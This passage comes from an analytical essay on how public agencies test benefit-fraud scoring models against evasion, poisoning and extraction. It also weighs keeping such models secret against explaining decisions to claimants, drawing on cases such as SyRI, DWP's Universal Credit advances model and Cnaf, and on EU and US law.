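Systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most black-box evasion papers that stated a limit assumed between 100 and 1,000. Poisoning papers mostly assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but 71.6% of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data.

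Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, but they found that each of the six attacks they considered was possible against some systems. About a third of the participants' systems met the conditions for black-box evasion, compared with 4% for white-box evasion. Only 4.8% of the participants, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance, so the survey is weak evidence about fraud detection. It also measured access, which is only one of the things an attacker needs.

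More recent work has not overturned the objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, rather than on a new search for such evidence.

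### When a hardened model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the objection into a calculation. (The first two also worked on the study of manipulated company accounts.) Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of cases that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other cases. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

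*z* < *A* × *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, a robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it makes more errors overall than the original. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the image network described earlier by about eight points.

Raff and colleagues point out that a missed attack may cost far more than an ordinary error, for example if the money goes abroad and cannot be recovered. If it costs *k* times as much, the same reasoning gives

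*z* < *k* × *p* × *A* / (1 − *p* + *k* × *p*)

With *k* = 10, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points, so the answer depends almost entirely on two numbers that an agency would have to estimate. Random audits can help estimate one of them, because adaptive fraud cannot be more common than fraud as a whole. The formula also treats all ordinary errors alike, but a benefit agency may consider it worse to flag an honest claimant than to miss a small fraud.

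Raff and colleagues judge poisoning to be unrealistic or impractical for an average company, and copying a model to be mostly solvable by other means. They consider evasion realistic unless it requires full knowledge of the model. They say governments and banks in particular should assess the risk and make their most exposed models more robust. They include governments because hostile states may attack them, a threat unlike benefit fraud. Benefit fraud is more like the threat to banks, which they attribute to the high potential reward.

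### Which tests survive the objection

The objection is much stronger against hardening a model than against testing it, because hardening can reduce accuracy every day the model is in use, while a test takes some staff time and leaves the model unchanged. The objection is also consistent with evasion happening. If real attackers work by guessing, a realistic test would have people guess too.

This reasoning supports a few tests. Investigators who know how fraud works can make a few dozen attempts to get false claims past a copy of the model, much as the contestants did in 2021. The agency can also run some claims through its whole process, since a claim that fools the model may still fail a document check. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend this focus on the whole system. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

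An agency has little reason to try imperceptible changes, or to simulate an outsider who changes a tenth of the training data. An attack that needs 100,000 queries is worth testing only if somebody could send that many.

White-box tests are still useful even if no outsider has white-box access, because the agency can score every claim a fraudster could file, as in the earlier example with 60 versions.

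Poisoning tests should focus on insiders who can edit labels, since they need to make far fewer changes than outsiders do. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each record and its label cryptographically, so that any later change can be detected. This would expose someone who edits the database, but not an investigator who enters a false label to begin with.

Testing the fraud score will not help against identity theft, and identity was the central problem in both the California and Shanghai cases. At the July 2026 hearing, a GAO witness said agencies had reported that Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, had a high failure rate and lacked fraud controls, according to FedScoop's *Federal response needed to fight AI-fueled digital identity fraud, panel says*. An agency with those problems should probably fix its identity check before hiring anyone to attack its fraud score.

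Attackers may still change their methods. Raff and colleagues expect that if organisations improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. An agency that knows its model's weak points in advance will be better prepared for such attacks, and it can test for those weak points without claiming that the attacks have begun.

### What law and guidance require

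Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring such tests. Under it, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, they must also include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a red team exercise, but a supplier would find it hard to show that these measures work without trying some attacks.

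The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list probably covers a score that feeds into a decision to stop someone's benefit, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only selects claims for review, like the fictional agency's. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile individuals. Tax authorities have more leeway because, according to the Act's preamble, systems for their administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

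These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so a European agency may legally run an untested fraud model for some time.

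The main US federal policy is a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It directs agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the practices include testing before deployment, continuing impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

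None of the practices Hunton lists is an adversarial test. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, tests before deployment must simulate expected real-world outcomes. An agency that expects fraudsters to adapt could simulate that, but one that tests only on last year's claims could plausibly say it has complied. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance and must disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance.

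NIST is working on more specific advice. Its standard catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53, was not designed with learned models in mind. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025) is a project to adapt the catalogue to different uses of AI, including predictive models such as fraud scores. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, with comments due by mid-February (NIST, 2026), and in August the project's website still offered that outline for review. The finished overlays will be optional, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

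Audit guidance is even more general. GAO refers agencies to its leading practices for managing fraud risks and has recommended that the Department of Defense add data analytics to its strategy. That advice is about using data to detect fraud, whereas Miller worries about fraudsters who learn to evade that detection.

No public agency appears to have published a test of its fraud model against evasion, poisoning or extraction. California compared its fraud tool with past decisions, but that comparison didn't include attempts to fool the tool. Some agencies may have run such tests and understandably kept them private, and many may be unable to run them. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. The survey is old and probably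 small, and it measured readiness rather than attacks.

### A proportionate test for the fictional agency

The earlier arithmetic already shows which claims the fictional agency's model will pass, and no attack algorithm could add to this. The model always passes a fraudster who has an old account and an unshared address, and always flags one who needs a new account and has no wage record.

The agency doesn't know how many fraudsters could make those changes, and only people who know the cases can say. Suppose the agency has 380 known false claims, none with a wage record, and the model flags 361 of them. Investigators go through the 361 files and judge what each fraudster could realistically have arranged.

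| What the fraudster could have arranged | Claims | Share of the maximum benefit that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Old account, unshared address | 60 | All of it |
| Old account, one other claim at the address | 90 | Just under 80% |
| Old account, two other claims at the address | 70 | Just under 27% |
| Only a new account | 141 | None |

On ordinary test data, the model misses 19 of the 380, or 5%. If everyone in the first row had adapted, it would have missed 79, or 21%. If those in the second row had also adapted and accepted a smaller payment, it would have missed 169, or 44%. The agency can now give a range for its model's robustness against an attacker it has described. These numbers leave out undiscovered false claims, which may come from the fraudsters who adapted best.

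In the second part of the test, two investigators who have never seen the weights each get 20 attempts to find a profitable false claim by guessing, using a copy of the model that answers only "paid" or "flagged". If they succeed within five attempts, a fraud ring could too. If they need all 20, keeping the weights secret may offer some protection.

The agency should also look for signs that somebody is already probing. It can compare the number of past claims that scored just below the threshold with the number just above it. If 400 claims scored between 1.8 and 2.0 and 380 between 2.0 and 2.2, there would be no cause for concern, but if the counts were 700 and 150, somebody might have learned where the threshold lies. Honest claimants with good advisers could produce the same pattern, so investigators would have to check a random sample of the 700 before drawing a conclusion.

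To check for poisoning, a second investigator could recheck 100 randomly chosen closed cases, including some marked as honest. This would probably catch an insider who had changed many labels, and would also reveal ordinary mistakes. The supplier's contract should give the agency a copy of the model to test and a record of its training data.

At ten minutes a file, the 361 judgements would take about 60 hours. If the guessing exercise took 32 hours and the rechecks 100, the whole test would take one person about five weeks. The agency would run the test before first using the model and again when it changes the features or retrains the model on a new kind of data.

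The agency should decide in advance what it would do with a bad result. The extra point for a missing wage record would catch some of the 60 adapting fraudsters, but it would also cause the harm to honest claimants described earlier. A larger random audit, or a check that the claimant lives at the address, might catch the same fraudsters with less harm to everyone else. Before changing any weight, the agency should run the new version on its honest claims and count how many more it would flag.

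## Secrecy, explanation and the honest claimant

An honest claimant whom the agency flags by mistake needs to know why before she can put it right. Suppose the agency flagged her because a bank merger gave her a new account number. If it tells her that the account prompted the review, she can send the bank's letter about the merger, and an investigator can clear her quickly. But a fraudster who gets the same explanation learns to keep his old account next time. If the agency explains nothing, both have to guess what prompted the review, and she doesn't know what she needs to prove.

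Agencies have often chosen secrecy. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes how the US tax authority scores returns to decide which to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret. Judges have accepted the argument that taxpayers who knew their scores could lower them to avoid an audit. Cofone and Strandburg note that people who argue this way rarely spell out how much harm gaming would do or how much benefit disclosure would bring.

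### The argument for secrecy

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- Disclosure tells fraudsters something useful about the model's features that they don't already know.
- They can change those features and still profit.
- The change gets false claims paid that the agency would otherwise have stopped.
- No other protection would work as well with less harm to honest people.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. The agency's form asks for a bank account and an address, so every claimant knows that the agency has both and may use them. Organised fraudsters can also learn from experience. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, give the example of US highway police, who looked for single car keys, fast-food bags and air fresheners as signs of a drug courier. A large smuggling operation can learn from where the police have stopped its drivers, which innocent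 travellers are less likely to know. The dishonest provider with 600 clients has the same advantage over a woman who files one claim.

Secrecy therefore works best against people who file once. They include amateur fraudsters, who may be numerous, but also most honest claimants.

The last premise needs support too, because Bambauer and Zarsky list several other ways to discourage gaming. An agency can collect data from more sources, add features, change the model often, or rely on features that people can't easily change. All of these have drawbacks, but an official who defends secrecy should be able to explain why none of them is an adequate substitute.

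### When disclosure enables gaming

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change, which can include lying, that alters a model's estimate without altering what the model is meant to estimate. They distinguish four kinds. At the fictional agency, a fraudster could avoid the model by applying through a call centre that doesn't use it, alter his conduct by going back to his old account, or alter an input by inventing a flat number. The fourth kind, obfuscation, floods a model with confusing cases, much as the provider could do by persuading 600 honest clients to open new accounts.

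Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure can't seriously increase harmful gaming unless four conditions all hold. The features must be only loosely connected to what the agency wants to know. People must be able to change them. The change must be worth the effort or expense. And it must improve the person's result without making her any more entitled to it.

The last condition matters for the claimant who added her flat number on an adviser's suggestion. By Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, she was gaming the system, because she changed her input to get a better answer and was no more honest than before. Cofone and Strandburg would probably call the change error correction, which they consider a benefit of disclosure.

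They also point out that some facts about a model, such as what it predicts, don't tell anyone what to change to get a different prediction. If the agency announces that its model predicts which claims investigators will label fraudulent, a fraudster can't use that information, but a critic can ask whether investigators also label honest mistakes as fraud.

Neither paper measures how much gaming follows a disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning also suits credit and parole better than benefits. They expect false inputs to matter little, because decision makers can check them or get the data from somebody else. But a benefit agency gets many facts from the claimant, and benefit fraud often consists of lying about them. Their optimism is therefore justified only for features that the agency verifies.

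### Which features the agency could disclose

Suppose a fraudster has a new account, no other claims at his address and no wage record, and asks for 90% of the maximum. His claim scores 3.35. The table shows what he could do if the agency disclosed one feature and he knew nothing about the others.

| Feature disclosed | What he can do about it | Best score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage record | Nothing, since employers file it | 3.35 | Flagged |
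| Other claims at the address | Nothing, since he has none | 3.35 | Flagged |
| Share of the maximum | Ask for only a tenth | 2.15 | Flagged |
| Bank account | Keep the old one, at a cost of 3 | 1.35 | Passed |

The agency could therefore tell everyone about the wage record without helping this fraudster. Telling everyone about the bank account would help him, because all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions hold. Many honest people change banks, he can keep his old account, keeping it costs him far less than the 13.5 his claim is worth, and his claim is still false. The original fraudster, who shares an address with two other open claims, would also need to know about the address.

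Even the wage record has an exception. A claimant with a wage record and no more than one other claim at his address can't score above 1.8, so the model will never flag him. If he is working and wants to hide part of his earnings, he learns from the disclosure that he is safe from the model. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt similarly argued that if a tax authority announces whom it targets for audits, everyone else can cheat more freely. Cofone and Strandburg quote the argument, but their conditions don't cover this case, because the man changes his behaviour without changing any feature.

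When a new account triggers a review, the agency has to weigh the two effects. Suppose it reviews 1,000 claims a year for this reason, and 200 of them are false. A review takes eight weeks if the claimant has to guess what to send, and two weeks if she knows. Giving the reason would save the 800 honest claimants 4,800 weeks of waiting. If 50 fraudsters a year used the information to get paid, secrecy would add 96 weeks of waiting for honest claimants for each false claim it stopped. If only five did, it would add 960 weeks.

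An agency may still prefer secrecy at 96 weeks per false claim, especially if the claims are large, but secrecy would be hard to defend at 960 weeks. The review of old files described in the previous section would give the agency an upper limit on how many known fraudsters could have kept their old accounts.

### SyRI

The Dutch government had to defend its secrecy about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) in court and lost. The system analysed a wide range of personal data to predict who was likely to commit benefit or tax fraud.

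According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, the Ministry of Social Affairs decided in 2017 to keep SyRI's risk models secret. The following year, the political party D66 drafted a motion asking the government to publish the algorithms or, if that was impossible, to allow a technical audit. The responsible state secretary, Tamara van Ark, warned that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour if they knew the risk models, and D66 never filed the motion.

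AlgorithmWatch objects that people already knew or could guess many of the factors. For example, it discusses low water use, which might suggest that nobody lives at an address. But the occupant may collect rainwater, live frugally or have a broken meter. She could easily prove any of these if told that her water use looked suspicious. A fraudster told the same thing could run the taps, although he would have to pay for the water.

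When civil society groups challenged the system, the government still refused to give meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions, according to Human Rights Watch (2020), which welcomed the court's later ruling. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. According to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, and was not transparent or verifiable enough.

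Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities did not persuade the court that they had to hide how the risk model worked. The court did not rule out that people would have gamed the model, but the government had asserted this danger without demonstrating it. The secrecy also made it harder for the government to convince the judges that the intrusion was proportionate.

Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. But it is a district court's ruling on one law, and doesn't oblige every agency to publish its model. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had stopped using SyRI in 2019, though Rotterdam kept using its own welfare model until 2021.

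### Partial disclosure in Britain

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model like the fictional one. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age adults, can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a public register, describes a supervised classifier that assesses these requests for fraud before the department pays.

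DWP did not always disclose this much. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reports that the department refused many freedom of information requests before an official audit in 2022 confirmed that it was using machine learning. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister declined to publish the results of trials because they contained "information that fraudulent actors could use".

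Since then, the department has released an internal analysis that found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish analyses of bias, and then published *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025). In September 2026, Parliament published a letter in which the department assessed the model's effectiveness.

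Most of this would be of little use to a fraudster. He can't change his age, and learning that the model treats older people differently doesn't tell him how to disguise a false request. At most, results by group might reassure members of groups the model rarely flags. The case for secrecy is stronger for features that applicants can change. DWP has published nothing comparable to a full list of weights.

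Secrecy may also protect only a modest amount of money. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model correctly flagged about 2,300 requests a year, less than 0.2% of the total. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, an average of about £570, so 2,300 average requests would come to about £1.3 million. But DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in advances. The model could have contributed to that fall while flagging few requests if it deters people from trying, though other measures were also part of the response.

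The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined whether the model discriminated against certain nationalities. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

### Published code in France

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses a statistical model to choose which households to check for errors in their benefits. A coalition of campaign groups and trade unions has been challenging the model before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, since October 2024. The Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union in the coalition, says in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that the public rights ombudsman confirmed serious discrimination.

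Cnaf had refused to disclose the code of the model it was using, but on 15 January 2026 it published on its website the code of a new version that it had started using that month. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading the case, Cnaf filed a brief five days later that still defended keeping the current version's code secret and did not mention the publication.

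Publication is less risky for Cnaf than it might be elsewhere, for two reasons. First, Cnaf increasingly takes income from payslips and benefit statements instead of relying on what claimants remember. It says people now confirm 96% of their declarations without asking for changes. A claimant who reads the code still can't easily alter what his employer reports, though he may be able to misstate his family circumstances. Second, the model finds only part of the fraud. Cnaf (2026) attributes 26% of detected fraud to the model and 30% to a national unit for high-value cases.

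The claimants welcome the code but say that transparency is not enough. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the claimants had obtained a 2025 internal study that recognised the earlier model's discriminatory effects. Publishing the code lets outsiders see which features affect the score, but it doesn't remove a feature that puts poorer households under more suspicion.

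It is not known whether gaming rose after either country's disclosures. Cnaf published its explanations with the code in January 2026, so they couldn't include evidence of the effects of releasing it, and DWP has mostly disclosed things that applicants can't change. A fair test would compare the share of false claims in random samples taken before and after publication. The number of frauds the model catches would be a poor measure, because it would fall whether fraudsters had learned to evade the model or had stopped cheating.

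### Duties to give reasons

The law limits how far an agency can keep its reasons secret, mostly when the agency takes money away from someone. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the government ends their benefits. The agency must notify them of its reasons, let them challenge the evidence, and state the grounds for its decision. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government.

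Neither case gives a claimant a right to see a fraud score. If the agency refuses the woman with the new account because it doubts that the account is hers, it has to say so. If it only reviews her claim and then pays, she may never have a decision to challenge.

US law already accepts some gaming in return for explanations. Bambauer and Zarsky note that police must document their grounds for every arrest and most searches, so they can't realistically keep their reasons secret. Credit law requires disclosure of the four main factors that lowered a person's score.

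In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. National law may permit such decisions if it protects the people affected. The GDPR also entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. An agency whose staff examine each flagged claim could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, but one that suspends payment whenever the score reaches 2.0 would find that harder to argue.

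In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the same court said that a person can demand an explanation of how the system actually used her data. Giving her a mathematical formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. Such a counterfactual explanation can reveal a point on the model's decision boundary. If the company claims trade secrecy, the court said, it must show the information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. National laws can restrict these rights to protect tax collection or social security.

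Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system. The authority must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An agency could probably do this without revealing the model's weights, by saying that a model selected the claim and that an official refused it because income exceeded the limit. Other laws may provide exceptions. The right applies only to systems in the Act's high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect until the postponed rules for that category apply.

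### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it gives a wrongly flagged claimant | What it gives a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer letters | Less help than now | Little |
| Confidential audit | Some protection against bias, but no help with her own claim | Nothing |
| Features without weights | An idea of what to prove | A lot, if the model is simple |
| Random checks | A fairer chance of avoiding review | Nothing he can use |
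| Reasons tied to legal eligibility | What to prove, and grounds for an appeal | Usually nothing new |

Vaguer letters put most of the burden on honest people. The woman with the new account might send payslips and a tenancy agreement and never think of the bank's letter. Asking every flagged claimant for the same documents, including a bank statement, would work better. She would then send the right one, and the request would not reveal which feature had raised her score. But they would all have more paperwork, including those whose problem has nothing to do with a bank.

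A confidential audit lets experts examine the whole model without making it public, but its value depends on whether the findings are released. Cnaf's critics had to obtain its internal study, and DWP released its first fairness analysis only after a freedom of information request. An agency can publish an audit's conclusions about errors and bias while withholding the features that people could exploit.

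Cofone and Strandburg favour disclosing a model's features but not their weights in many cases, because people who don't know how the features combine will struggle to game the model. This may be true of a model with hundreds of features, but not of the fictional score, which always passes a fraudster with an old account and an unshared address. He needs the weights only if he can't arrange both and has to work out how much money to give up.

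Yoo (2024) raises a different objection in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, arguing that even features and weights together are not enough without information about the training data. An agency could safely publish some of that information. For example, disclosing that its model was trained only on people whom investigators already suspected would help fraudsters little but would alert critics to a serious weakness.

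An agency that checks claims at random can give a completely honest reason, "we chose your claim by lot", and nobody can use it to avoid the next draw. Random checks also reach claimants the model never flags, such as the man with a wage record. Cnaf's (2025) note on its new model records its ethics committee's view that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. Random checks mostly trouble honest people, so an agency would probably use them alongside a score.

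Reasons tied to legal eligibility help an individual appeal the most, and they usually reveal little about the score. A claimant who learns that the agency couldn't confirm her employment knows what to send. Some requests for documents will still hint at a feature used in the score, but letting an honest person answer is worth that small risk.

But such reasons help only when there is a decision to contest. Imane, the mother in Rotterdam, needed to know why the city kept choosing her for investigation. The harm of such reviews has received little study. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of a British review scheme that will reach millions, is based on interviews with 22 people who had been through it. To help people in Imane's position, an agency would have to publish how often it investigates each group and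 how often it finds nothing, and let people it has cleared ask why it chose them again.
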